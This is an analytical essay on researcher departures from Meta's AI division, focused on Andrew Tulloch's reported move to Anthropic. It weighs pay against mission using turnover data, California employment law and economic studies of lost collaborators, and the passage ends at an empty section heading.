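The National CIO Review's *Turnover Hits Meta’s New AI Division as Early Hires Exit* names four people who left that summer. Meta had recruited Avi Verma and Ethan Knight from OpenAI. Bert Maher had helped build PyTorch, and Tony Liu had managed teams working on the chips used to train models. The table adds the best-documented exits of 2026.

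| Who | When | Time at Meta | Destination | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avi Verma | Summer 2025 | Never started | Back to OpenAI | None found |
| Ethan Knight | Summer 2025 | Less than a month | Back to OpenAI | None found |
| Bert Maher | Summer 2025 | 12 years | Anthropic | None found |
| Tony Liu | Summer 2025 | More than 8 years | Unknown | None found |
| Jiahui Yu | August 2026 | 14 months | His own startup | A neglected problem |
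| Andrew Tulloch | September 2026 | 11 months | Anthropic, reportedly | None |
| Virtue AI team | October 2026 | 3 to 4 months | Unknown | Meta ended the arrangement |

Yu is the most senior of these apart from Tulloch. Zuckerberg had named him as one of 11 key recruits in the memo that announced the division, and he helped set up TBD Lab, where he led work on models that handle images and video as well as text. He announced his exit in a public post, which 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026) reported on August 13, California time, eight days after Meta released Muse Spark 1.2. Yu wrote that he wanted to give all his effort to something that he had come to see as vital to humanity's future and that few people were exploring. He did not say what it was.

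Yu's explanation is the best support in the table for the idea that purpose matters more than pay. But Altman and Amodei had a different kind of purpose in mind, since Yu did not leave for a rival lab with a better mission. Founders of AI startups can also become extremely rich. 智东西 reported in a headline that Zuckerberg hired Yu for 700 million yuan, about $100 million, but it inferred this from Altman's general remarks about Meta's offers and did not cite a contract.

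The Virtue AI case is different because Meta ended the arrangement. In June 2026, Meta hired the AI security startup's three founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, along with members of their team, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). On October 2, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting them go. Meta spokesman Andy Stone blamed clashing styles of work and said that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". They did not leave for a higher offer or a better cause, so their exit is not evidence about whether pay keeps researchers. It is some evidence that hiring whole teams quickly can produce bad matches.

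Several other departures are less well documented. Ruoming Pang, whom Meta recruited from Apple, had also left by August 2026, according to 智东西. Fei Xia has reportedly moved from Meta to Anthropic, but the date and reason are unconfirmed. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta hired three people from OpenAI's computing team in April and that one of them, whom it neither names nor quotes, had quit by July because of the culture in Meta's infrastructure organisation. Altman had predicted this kind of problem.

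Zhao stayed at Meta. He reportedly threatened to leave soon after he arrived, according to The Decoder, and got a new title. Meta had already offered him money, so if the title persuaded him to stay, the company kept one of its most important researchers by giving him status and authority.

These names don't show the rate of departure, because the articles include people who are well known or who left quickly. Wikipedia's *Meta Superintelligence Labs* puts the division at about 3,000 employees in 2025, so the eight people Business Insider counted were less than 0.3% of it. If a division that size lost 10% of its staff a year, about 50 people would leave in two months, and most of them would never appear in the news.

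The small group of expensive recruits is a more useful comparison, but here too the numbers are incomplete. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025) found at the end of August 2025 that only one active member of TBD Lab had left. Verma had never started there, and neither had Rishabh Agarwal, another researcher whose exit made the news. A year later, 智东西 named Yu as the only one of the 11 people in Zuckerberg's memo who had left. It mentioned Pang in the same sentence, but another report says he was not on the list. If nobody else had left unnoticed, ten of the 11 were still at Meta after about 14 months, which would count against the claim that people who come for money soon leave.

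Those who stayed may have been waiting for their shares to vest. Supporters of the purpose view could fairly say that 14 months is too short a test, and that a better one will come when most of the 2025 shares have vested.

### What researchers say they want

No public survey appears to ask researchers at the leading labs to rank pay, computing power, colleagues, freedom to publish and safety. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, and journalists tend to interview people who have just changed jobs.

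Researchers told Axios that they care deeply about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and freedom to follow their preferred technical approach. The article does not mention freedom to publish, which is a separate matter. But some researchers also wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before any public offering, and some feared that AI would eventually automate much of their work and end their bargaining power. A researcher with that fear has good reason to take the best offer now, even from a company they do not plan to stay at for long.

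An anonymous industry source made a stronger claim in The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*. The source said that at least a few hundred leading researchers and engineers were "post-money", meaning that they could afford to retire and would only join or stay at a company if they believed in its vision and leadership. The logic is that a second $100 million changes a person's life much less than the first. By February 2026, The Verge's podcast Decoder had titled an episode *Money no longer matters to AI's top talent*.

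But Meta hired as many as ten of OpenAI's top people in 2025, and The Verge concluded that it had offered enough money to overcome their loyalty. Wealth in shares may not feel secure, so someone worth $50 million on paper can still feel unable to ignore an offer. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser who works with newly rich technology employees, told Axios that people with "a ton of equity comp" very often ask her what would happen if their luck changed.

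The VC Corner's *Anthropic Just Hired a Nobel Laureate* argues that mission still motivates people. It cites Heather Doshay, a partner at SignalFire, who told The Wall Street Journal that when she asked candidates to name their dream company, they chose Anthropic more often than any other. The newsletter also claims that recruits such as the Nobel laureate John Jumper could have earned more elsewhere, but it gives no figures for what they earned or turned down. Doshay's candidates may also have been attracted by the prospect of owning Anthropic shares.

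A better study would ask researchers to choose between pairs of imaginary jobs, for example one with $10 million a year and 500 chips for experiments, and another with $5 million and 5,000 chips. The jobs could also differ in the lab's safety policy, its rank among competitors and its rules on publishing. With enough of these choices, an economist could estimate how much pay the average researcher would give up for each feature. The choices would still be hypothetical, but they would be much more informative than answers to a question about whether people care about the mission.

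Some motives have little to do with either side of the argument. Lilian Weng, who co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Tulloch, left it in July 2026, saying that being a founder was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Within days, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI. Luke Metz, another co-founder, had already returned to OpenAI earlier that year and then moved to Meta in August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). His reasons are unknown, but whatever sense of purpose OpenAI offered did not keep him there.

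### Tulloch's three decisions

Anyone who uses Tulloch as an example has to explain why he refused Meta's offer in 2025, accepted another that October on undisclosed terms, and left eleven months later.

Tulloch may have refused Meta's offer for financial reasons rather than out of a sense of purpose. He owned part of Thinking Machines Lab, and his stake could have been worth more to him than the offer. If he held 5%, a hypothetical figure, his stake would have been worth $600 million at the July 2025 valuation of $12 billion, and $2.5 billion before dilution at the $50 billion valuation the company was discussing by the end of the year. On those numbers, someone who cared only about money could reasonably have refused Meta's package.

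He may have given up much of that stake when he joined Meta. If he did, and Meta did not replace it, he went there for something other than pay. He may have been drawn by Meta's computing power, which was more than a startup could buy, or by the 11 years he had already spent there. It is equally possible that Meta covered the loss and added more, in which case pay could explain the move.

If the Journal's sources are right, Tulloch's move to Anthropic fits almost any explanation of why he left. Anthropic has the mission that Amodei describes and reportedly pays the highest salaries in the industry. Its best model was also ahead of Meta's, and Kan and colleagues had written in July that the leading edge of AI increasingly felt like a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who wanted to make AI safe, get rich or be on the winning side would have made the same choice.

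Anthropic's stock market listing makes his motives even harder to separate. The company had announced in June 2026 that it had filed to go public, so Tulloch would have known that its shares might soon be tradable. It listed on November 19, ten weeks after the first report that he was joining. His potential gain depends on how many shares Anthropic promised him, at what price and on what schedule, none of which is public.

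A source told Axios that Anthropic has a standard process for pay and does not negotiate: "What you're offered is what you get." If that applied to Tulloch, Anthropic may not have replaced the Meta shares he lost by leaving early, and he might have accepted a large immediate loss, which would support the case that pay does not hold researchers. However, companies often make exceptions for the people they want most, and TNW assumed that Anthropic could outbid nearly anyone for him. Even on standard terms, he would have been exchanging unvested Meta shares for shares in a company that many investors expected to grow faster.

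## The case that such moves are normal

Tulloch's exit may have been ordinary turnover. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, they compete for the same small group of people, and anyone in that group can expect regular offers. If so, Tulloch would have had good offers wherever he worked, and his departure is weak evidence about Meta. In August 2025, a Meta spokesperson called the first departures from the company's new AI division normal. Although most employers would say the same, economists have found some good reasons to believe it.

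### Why short stays are common

In *Job Matching and the Theory of Turnover* (1979), Boyan Jovanovic modelled a job as something the employer and the new recruit can't judge properly until the work begins. They learn from experience how well they suit each other, and the poor matches end. Turnover is therefore higher among fairly recent recruits than among long-serving staff. A company that hires more than 50 specialists in one summer, as Meta did, should expect some to leave over the next year or two even if it treats them all well.

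The number of bidders also affects how likely a researcher is to leave. Suppose four rival labs each make a famous researcher one serious offer a year, and the researcher has a 5% chance of accepting each. The chance of leaving within the year is about 19%, almost four times the 5% chance for an equally contented colleague who gets only one such offer.

### The founders of Thinking Machines Lab

The later careers of the startup's six co-founders fit this account well:

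| Co-founder | First move from the startup | Second move |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Meta, October 2025 | Anthropic, reportedly, September 2026 |
| Barret Zoph | OpenAI, January 2026 | Google, August 2026 |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI, January 2026 | Meta, August 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI, reportedly, July 2026 | None known |
| John Schulman | Still chief scientist in April 2026 | |
| Mira Murati | Still chief executive in April 2026 | |

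Zoph and Metz each stayed at OpenAI for about seven months, less time than Tulloch spent at Meta. Fried reported on August 24 that Metz would start at Meta that week and work under Alexandr Wang. In little more than two weeks, Meta gained one of the six co-founders and learned that it was losing another.

Zoph returned to Google, which he had joined in 2016 and left for OpenAI in 2022. The move was his fourth change of employer in four years. According to IT之家's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026), he became a vice-president of research, and a Google spokesperson said the company wanted his expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training for its Gemini models.

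The January departures involved more than better offers. Murati reportedly told staff that the startup had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct". But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote in a memo that Zoph had told Murati on a Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him that Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. Zoph did not respond on the record to Kahn and Goldman.

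A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the exits had "more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The same person mentioned frustration that the startup's product plans were unclear, though they had recently become clearer. Kahn and Goldman added that young labs may struggle to get enough chips. Zoph was to report to Simo, not to OpenAI's head of research, so he may also have wanted to work on products.

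Several exits in a short time can therefore reveal weaknesses in a company, even if a single exit reveals little. By April 2026, The Next Web had counted five members of the startup's wider founding team at Meta, three at OpenAI and one at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It named only two of the five at Meta, Tulloch and Joshua Gross. Gross had built the startup's fine-tuning product, Tinker, and joined Meta in March.

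Soumith Chintala, the creator of PyTorch, left Meta for the startup and became its chief technology officer. But the startup had nine departures and one well-known arrival, and most of the nine went to companies with far more money and chips. The founders' careers are good evidence that people move often, but weaker evidence that they move equally in every direction.

### Gains and losses at Google and Anthropic

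Larger labs lose prominent people too. In June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, left in August after 27 years. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind shakeup* that he was founding a startup, Discovery Loop, with three other senior Google researchers, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat. Google announced Zoph's return about three weeks later.

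Anthropic also hired Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, in May 2026. Axios reported that he would start a team that uses Claude to speed up pre-training research. He had been running an education startup, Eureka Labs, so no rival lab lost him. Haranas (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* that Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of xAI, joined Anthropic the same month to work on computing capacity. Anthropic later lost Tom Blomfield and Jacob Coxon.

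However, Anthropic gains many more people from its rivals than it loses to them. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. The ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to one.

Part of that gap comes from the difference in the companies' sizes. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, and 1% of each company's engineers moved to the other, five would go to Anthropic for every one who went to DeepMind. But for the ratio to reach 11 to one, DeepMind's engineers would have to switch at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's. Anthropic was evidently the more attractive employer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that departures are no evidence about the company people leave.

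Nolan (2026) interviewed five current and former DeepMind employees for *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. They attributed the exits to large cash offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in AI, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Tom Hurd, founder of the data company Zeki, noted that the losses coincided with tighter rules on publishing research. One former engineer said people who had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products for Google.

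One person's departure can also reveal something about Meta if that person explains it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, left in November 2025 after the company asked him to report to Wang, and told the Financial Times, "You don't tell a researcher what to do." Tulloch has not explained why he left.

### California law

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids a contract to the extent that it stops someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. Employers in the state therefore generally cannot hold an engineer to a promise not to work for a competitor, even for a few months. Section 16600.5, in force since 2024, extends the rule to agreements signed outside California and lets employees sue an employer that tries to enforce one. Tulloch could have resigned from Meta and started at Anthropic the next day.

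Section 16601 makes an exception for people who sell a business. The buyer can have them agree not to compete with the business in the area where it operated. If Zuckerberg had succeeded in buying Thinking Machines Lab, he could probably have asked Tulloch, as a selling shareholder, for such a promise. He could not require one from Tulloch as an ordinary employee, so unvested stock was Meta's main financial means of keeping him.

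Employers cannot easily avoid the rule by agreeing among themselves. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million in 2015 to settle a lawsuit by employees who accused them of promising not to recruit one another's staff.

Engineers can take their skill and experience to a rival, but California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act (Civil Code section 3426 onward) and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 both let a company sue a former employee who takes or uses its secrets, such as unpublished code. A California appeals court ruled in Whyte v. Schlage Lock (2002) that an employer cannot block a new job merely by arguing that the person will inevitably use its secrets there. The employer needs evidence of actual or threatened misuse.

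*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) looked for the effect of these rules in data on college-educated men. Men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than men in computer clusters outside California. Rates elsewhere in the state's computer industry were similar, which suggests that the law played some part. Outside the computer industry, however, Californians changed employers no more often than other Americans, so the law seems to permit frequent moves but not to cause them on its own.

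DeepMind, which is based in London, can use non-compete clauses that California would not enforce. According to The Next Web, it has held people to clauses of six to twelve months on full salary. These probably delay more moves than they prevent, since, as Nolan reported, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI together hired 60% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026. Meta's share was 21%, second to Anthropic's 25%, so many researchers were still willing to go there.

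### Whether Meta loses people faster than its rivals

The argument that Tulloch's exit was normal would be much weaker if Meta lost researchers unusually fast. The big labs don't appear to publish retention rates for their researchers, so outsiders estimate turnover from public information such as online career profiles.

Nolan reported the most recent comparison, by the British company Zeki. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, using information compiled in August 2026. It left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. In 2025, by its count, Meta hired three people for these jobs for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22. DeepMind went from about 12 hires per departure in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026.

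The other main source, SignalFire (2025), is older. It used its own database of more than 650 million professionals to estimate what share of employees stay for two years. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) explains that the rate is the share of people hired at least two years earlier who were still at the company at the end of their second year. TechRepublic reports that they were hired between 2021 and early 2023. Fortune describes them as people hired "over the last two years", which is wrong because hardly any of those people would have reached the end of a second year.

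| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per leaver in 2025 (Nolan, from Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

Hires per leaver is a poor measure of retention because it also depends on how fast a company is growing. Suppose two labs each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100, but one hires 200 people and the other hires 2,200. The first has two hires per leaver and the second has 22.

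Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year since 2022, so a team of 100 would become 252. With 22 hires per leaver, the team gains 21 people for each departure, so a gain of 152 implies that about seven people left, or 4% of the average staff over the year. The same calculation for OpenAI, which grew by 97% a year, gives 14%. Both results are approximate because they combine a growth rate averaged over several years with a ratio for 2025 alone.

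Nolan's article gives no growth rate for Meta, and the estimated departure rate depends heavily on it. If Meta's research staff grew by 10% in 2025, about 5% left, compared with about 17% if it grew by 40%. Meta would have lost researchers faster than Anthropic if its research staff grew by more than about 9%, but faster than OpenAI only if it grew by more than about a third. Meta hired heavily that summer, then cut roughly 600 jobs in AI research and infrastructure in October, according to The Next Web. Unless Zeki excluded those cuts, they count as exits, although the people affected did not choose to leave.

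**SignalFire's rates** are true retention rates, but they are no better as evidence about Meta's AI lab. Everyone included in them joined before Meta's 2025 hiring campaign. Dataconomy presents Meta's 64% as a benchmark for large technology companies, so it probably covers the whole workforce, including advertising sales staff. Meta also announced about 21,000 job cuts in late 2022 and early 2023, which would have removed many recent recruits. SignalFire invests in startups, so it benefits when people see them as good places to work.

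The Anthropic group was also small, because the company was founded in 2021. If it contained 200 people, the margin of error on its 80% would be five to six percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish it from DeepMind's 78%. That margin would not explain the larger gap between Anthropic and Meta.

SignalFire also estimated how many engineers each company was hiring in mid-2025 for every one who left. Tech Today's *SignalFire* appears to put the figures at 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google, but it is a secondhand article about data the Wall Street Journal had reported and should be treated with caution. Zeki ranked the companies in the same order, but its figure for Anthropic is eight times as high. The two firms counted different jobs over different periods, and such a large difference suggests that the ranking is more reliable than the numbers.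 According to OODA Loop, SignalFire also cautioned that established companies like Meta and Google should not be expected to grow as fast as young ones.

Meta therefore probably loses researchers faster than Anthropic. It is unclear whether it loses them faster than OpenAI or DeepMind. The published figures do not separate out Meta Superintelligence Labs, let alone the small group Tulloch worked in.

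### How surprising one exit is

SignalFire's rates can still give a sense of scale. If people leave at a steady pace, Meta's two-year retention rate of 64% means that about 18% leave within their first eleven months, while Anthropic's 80% means that about 10% do. Among 50 expensive recruits, that would be nine departures at Meta's rate and five at Anthropic's. Journalists would have had several departures to write about in either case, so one well-known person's departure is little evidence of which rate applied.

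Unvested stock should make early exits rarer than these figures suggest, and offers from rivals should make them more common among famous researchers, but nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Ordinary turnover can also look dramatic when it builds up over several years. Nolan described heavy losses from the DeepMind team behind AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because 13 of the 29 people named on its paper had left. The paper came out in 2021, so the team lost about 11% a year. SignalFire's 78% figure for DeepMind as a whole implies a loss of nearly 12% a year.

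Nolan also reported a "net loss" of specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound, because they made up 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers but only 15.6% of its recruits. However, with two recruits for every leaver, 31 such specialists would arrive for every 19 who left, so DeepMind would still be gaining them, though more slowly than other staff.

### Isolating the effect of pay

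Even a reliable retention rate for Meta's lab would not show whether high pay makes researchers stay. Meta differs from Anthropic in its products, managers, models and share price, any of which could affect how long people stay. A better comparison would track Meta researchers who do similar work at the same level, some on exceptional pay packages and some on ordinary ones.

That comparison has a problem too, because Meta presumably made its largest offers to the people its rivals also wanted most. If they left more often than their colleagues, it may be because they received more outside offers, and they might have left even sooner without the extra money. An economist would need to know who received outside offers, which employers often don't know.

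Pay differences that arise by chance would solve much of this. In *Fairness and Frictions*, Dube, Giuliano and Leonard (2019) studied such differences at a large American retailer. The company rounded pay into steps, so workers who had earned within a cent of each other received new wages that differed by ten cents an hour. Those with the smaller raise were much more likely to quit, mostly because they now earned less than their colleagues rather than because they could earn more elsewhere. Hourly retail workers differ greatly from AI researchers, but the result is consistent with the worry that Meta's offers could drive away its existing staff.

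Meta's share awards might contain a similar accident, because the company converts a dollar amount into shares at a recent average price. Suppose two equally senior researchers each receive a $60 million award a few months apart, the first at a share price of $600 and the second at $750. The first gets 100,000 shares and the second 80,000. If the price then settles at $700, their awards are worth $70 million and $56 million, a difference unrelated to talent or motivation. If people with luckier award dates stayed longer, pay would be the likely reason.

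No such study of AI researchers appears to have been published. Meta could do one because it has the dates of its awards and resignations, but a few dozen star recruits may be too few for a clear result, so it would have to include many of its less famous researchers as well.

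## What a lab loses when a leading researcher goes

When a leading researcher leaves, the lab loses their future work and the help they gave colleagues, and some of what they know may reach a rival. Economists have measured these losses among biologists, physicists, inventors and stock analysts, but apparently nobody has measured them at a company that trains frontier models. The economists found that most of the damage falls on a small circle of close collaborators, unless the employer also fails to find good replacements.

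The most reliable studies are based on departures that had nothing to do with how the work was going, such as sudden deaths. Ordinary departures are a poor guide because people often leave teams that are already in trouble and would have declined anyway.

### Replacing the person

The economist Fabian Waldinger was able to compare the loss of people with the loss of facilities in German and Austrian science departments. The Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and "politically unreliable" scientists from universities in Germany in 1933 and in Austria in 1938. Some departments lost more than 60% of their staff, while others lost nobody. Allied bombs later destroyed some departments' buildings but not others.

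Waldinger (2016) found in *Bombs, brains, and science* that a department's output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely departments differ) when it lost 10% of its scientists, but by only 0.05 when it lost 10% of its facilities. In an earlier draft, Waldinger (2012) found that bombed departments had recovered by 1961, while those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. The draft also found that losing one scientist from the top 5% lowered a department's long-run output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations.

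Waldinger estimates that the affected departments published 9,576 fewer papers in leading journals between 1933 and 1980 than they otherwise would have, a fall of about a third. The dismissed scientists themselves produced only 1,181 such papers. Most of the loss therefore came later, and a key reason was that the departments hired weaker scientists afterwards, especially the departments that had lost their best.

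This is the most worrying result for any employer, but it probably applies only weakly to Meta. The German departments had lost many colleagues at once, under a government that barred some of the best candidates from replacing them. Meta can recruit anyone willing to come, and it had just hired Luke Metz. One resignation would have a similar effect only if it discouraged good candidates from joining, which is more likely after several departures.

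If Meta took six months to hire a good replacement, who then needed another three to learn the lab's systems, it would go nine months without a comparable researcher. That is a long time for a company that released a new version of Muse Spark about every four weeks that summer.

### The people who worked with them

Researchers also help their colleagues by suggesting ideas, catching mistakes and teaching. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) estimated how much of this help disappears when an eminent scientist dies. Among 10,349 leading life scientists in the United States, they found 112 who had died suddenly at 67 or younger while still active in research. They then followed 5,267 of those scientists' co-authors at American medical schools and compared them with similar researchers whose eminent co-authors had not died.

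The co-authors' output, weighted by the standing of the journals, fell by about 8% and did not recover. Their output of papers written without the star fell by about 5%, so they had lost more than a partner for joint papers. The drop was 12% for those who worked on the topics closest to the star's. It was no larger for co-authors at the star's own institution, or for those whose star was well connected to the main government funder. The study concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

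Each star had 47 of these co-authors on average, so an 8% loss for each adds up to the output of nearly four co-authors. Only about 12% of them, or six per star, worked at the star's institution. Their combined loss was about half of one person's output, and other employers bore the rest. A company would bear a larger share of the loss, because most of its researchers' collaborators are also its employees.

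In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) studied inventors, a less unusual group than eminent biologists. Many worked for companies. Using American tax and patent records, they found 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger and matched each with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents. Eight years after the deaths, the dead inventors' co-inventors earned 4% less than the living inventors' co-inventors. Their patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower.

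Each inventor who died left about three co-inventors, so their combined loss of patents was a little under half of one inventor's output. Inventors at the same company who had never patented anything with the person who died produced slightly more patents afterwards, perhaps because they gained promotions or resources.

Jaravel and colleagues traced most of the loss to the end of collaborations between people who had learned over time to work well together. The surviving inventor lost an average of about $3,900 a year in income, and the loss was about $1,100 a year larger for each extra year between the pair's first and last joint patents. Tulloch had been back at Meta for only 11 months, so he had less time to build such partnerships, although some from his first 11 years there may have lasted.

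In *Peer effects in science* (2012), Waldinger followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany and found that losing colleagues in the same department, even very good ones, did not make them less productive. A draft, *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008), reports that losing an average co-author reduced a scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only if the two had published together in the previous four years.

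| Study | Who died or left | Whose output fell | Average fall | Who was unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues | 112 eminent life scientists | Co-authors | 5–8% | Co-authors with only a slight connection |
| Jaravel and colleagues | 4,714 inventors | Co-inventors | 15% after eight years | Other inventors at the company |
| Waldinger | Scientists dismissed by the Nazi government | Recent co-authors | 12.5% (physics), 16.5% (chemistry) | Other scientists in the department |

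All three studies found that the loss fell on direct collaborators, and that sharing a building or an employer mattered little. They differ on what was lost. Azoulay and colleagues found that old collaborators suffered almost as much as recent ones, which points to a loss of ideas. Waldinger found no loss among old collaborators, and Jaravel and colleagues found that the loss came mainly from joint work that could no longer happen. Part of the difference may come from who died, since Jaravel and colleagues also found a much larger effect when the inventor was in the top 2% by citations.

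These figures probably understate the effect on beginners, because Azoulay and colleagues measured only established faculty. In another version of his work, also called *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger reports that the quality of a department's professors mattered a great deal to its doctoral students, who did not yet have contacts elsewhere. A junior engineer who learned to run large training jobs beside Tulloch may therefore lose more than a senior colleague would.

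A star's absence can also help some people. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) summarises a later paper by Azoulay and others, who found that after a star died, scientists who had never worked with the star published 8% more in the star's field. Their additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Many of these scientists were newcomers who had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star. In a lab, a departure might free up chips for an engineer to test an approach that a famous colleague had dismissed.

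### Whether performance moves with the person

If a star's performance depended partly on the old employer, a rival gains less from the move than the old employer loses. The best-known evidence is about stock analysts, who study companies and advise investors. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) tracked 1,052 analysts who had appeared in a magazine's annual ranking of the best and who worked at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. When they changed banks, their performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

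Results varied widely around the average. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that analysts who moved to a weaker bank or moved alone did worst. Those who moved between equally capable banks did worse for two years, and those who moved to a better bank or brought teammates showed no significant decline. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch told Groysberg and colleagues about spending three days getting information that an assistant there could have found in under an hour.

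This evidence is weaker than the evidence from deaths and dismissals because the analysts chose to move. Some may have left when they sensed their best years were over. The ranking also came from the votes of professional investors, who judged service as well as forecasts, so an analyst could drop in the ranking because the new bank had a worse sales team. The comparison with analysts who stayed solves only part of these problems.

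Tulloch's move is probably most like an analyst's move to an equally capable firm or a better one. Meta has vast computing power, but Anthropic had the stronger model when he reportedly chose to go there. Judging by the analysts' record, he might need up to two years to return to his old level, or his performance might not drop at all. He reportedly went alone, which makes a smooth start less likely. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, supports this. After a company's bankruptcy, inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less important patents, but those who moved to a new employer together became more productive.

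Evidence is mixed on how a star analyst's departure affects the bank left behind. In an earlier version of the analyst study, Groysberg and Nanda found that investors treated a star's departure as neither good nor bad news for the old bank. But *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* (2015) examined what happened after regulators barred twelve large banks from linking analysts' pay to their investment banking revenue. Many top-ranked analysts left the industry, and their banks then lost market share in helping companies sell shares. Banks that had lost better analysts saw larger declines.

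These results may be compatible, because a bank's share price reflects the whole bank. One analyst's work can matter a great deal to one line of business and still be too small a part of the bank to move the price much. Meta's share price would be an equally poor measure of what Tulloch's lab lost when he left.

Researchers also leave their equipment behind. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied about a hundred fires, floods and other accidents at research institutions in Europe and North America. The heads of the damaged laboratories published 16% less on average and showed no sign of recovering 20 years later. The lasting harm came from losing things they had made themselves, such as genetic strains and custom instruments. Those who lost only equipment they could buy again were back to normal within about two years.

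An AI lab's chips are expensive, but it can buy more of them. Its training software, cleaned data and records of earlier runs are more like custom instruments, because its own staff built them over years. All of these stay with the lab when an engineer resigns. Rather like a scientist whose lab has burned down, the engineer has to start again with someone else's tools, although Anthropic's are already very good.

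### Hundreds of people and one model

None of these studies covers a workplace quite like TBD Lab. Azoulay and colleagues cautioned that collaboration might work differently in fields that depend more on expensive equipment. A biologist who loses a collaborator still has a laboratory and other projects. Engineers on a frontier model share chips, code and often a training run, so it is hard to say which of them count as close collaborators.

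The loss depends heavily on how many colleagues become less productive. Suppose a team of 200 loses its best engineer. If only the ten people who worked most closely with the engineer become 8% less productive, the team loses 0.8 of one person's work. If everyone who remains does, it loses the work of about 16 people.

The lower figure is probably closer for someone who mainly writes code. Colleagues can keep using a program after its author leaves, and in the study by Jaravel and colleagues, the other inventors who worked for the same employer as the person who died suffered no measurable loss. The higher figure is more plausible for someone who makes decisions that everyone else's work depends on, such as whether to stop a faulty run.

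Scarce experience is worth most in such decisions. A hypothetical training run that costs $300 million and lasts 60 days costs $5 million a day. If an engineer who has seen a similar fault before finds its cause three days sooner than colleagues would have, the lab saves $15 million.

But more people in a lab gain this experience each time it completes a large run. Everyone who watched Muse Spark's training learned something, including how Tulloch and the other senior engineers responded when things went wrong. A well-run lab also keeps the code, the settings and a log of each decision. Those records are less useful without the reasons for each decision, which people under pressure to release a model every month tend not to write down.

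AI systems that write much of a lab's code reduce its dependence on any one programmer. They can explain an unfamiliar program to a newcomer or rewrite it after its author leaves.

The same tools may make good judgement more valuable, at least for a while. If code becomes much easier to write, a lab can try many more ideas than it has chips to test at full size, so someone still has to choose among them. An engineer who used to direct five colleagues might direct five colleagues and a hundred AI agents, so a bad choice would waste more. This advantage would shrink if AI systems chose experiments as well as the best engineers.

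A lab loses most when someone leaves during a training run or just before a release, because there is no time to hand over the work. If Albergotti's source is right that Tulloch waited until Muse was out, he spared Meta some of that loss.

Losing one leading engineer probably sets a lab of this size back by weeks or months in one area of its work, and is unlikely to determine how it ranks against its rivals. This estimate is rough because it relies on evidence from other professions. The setback would be greater if the engineer was the only person who understood an essential system, or if several others also left.

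A delayed decline might also be easier to see at an AI lab than in the academic studies. MIT News reported that the decline among the dead biologists' collaborators did not appear until several years later. Jaravel and colleagues also found a gradual decline, which was faster in technologies where inventions take less time to reach a patent. AI labs work faster than either group, so the effects of a departure could show within months, although researchers would have to separate them from the effects of many other changes.

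### What an engineer may take to a rival

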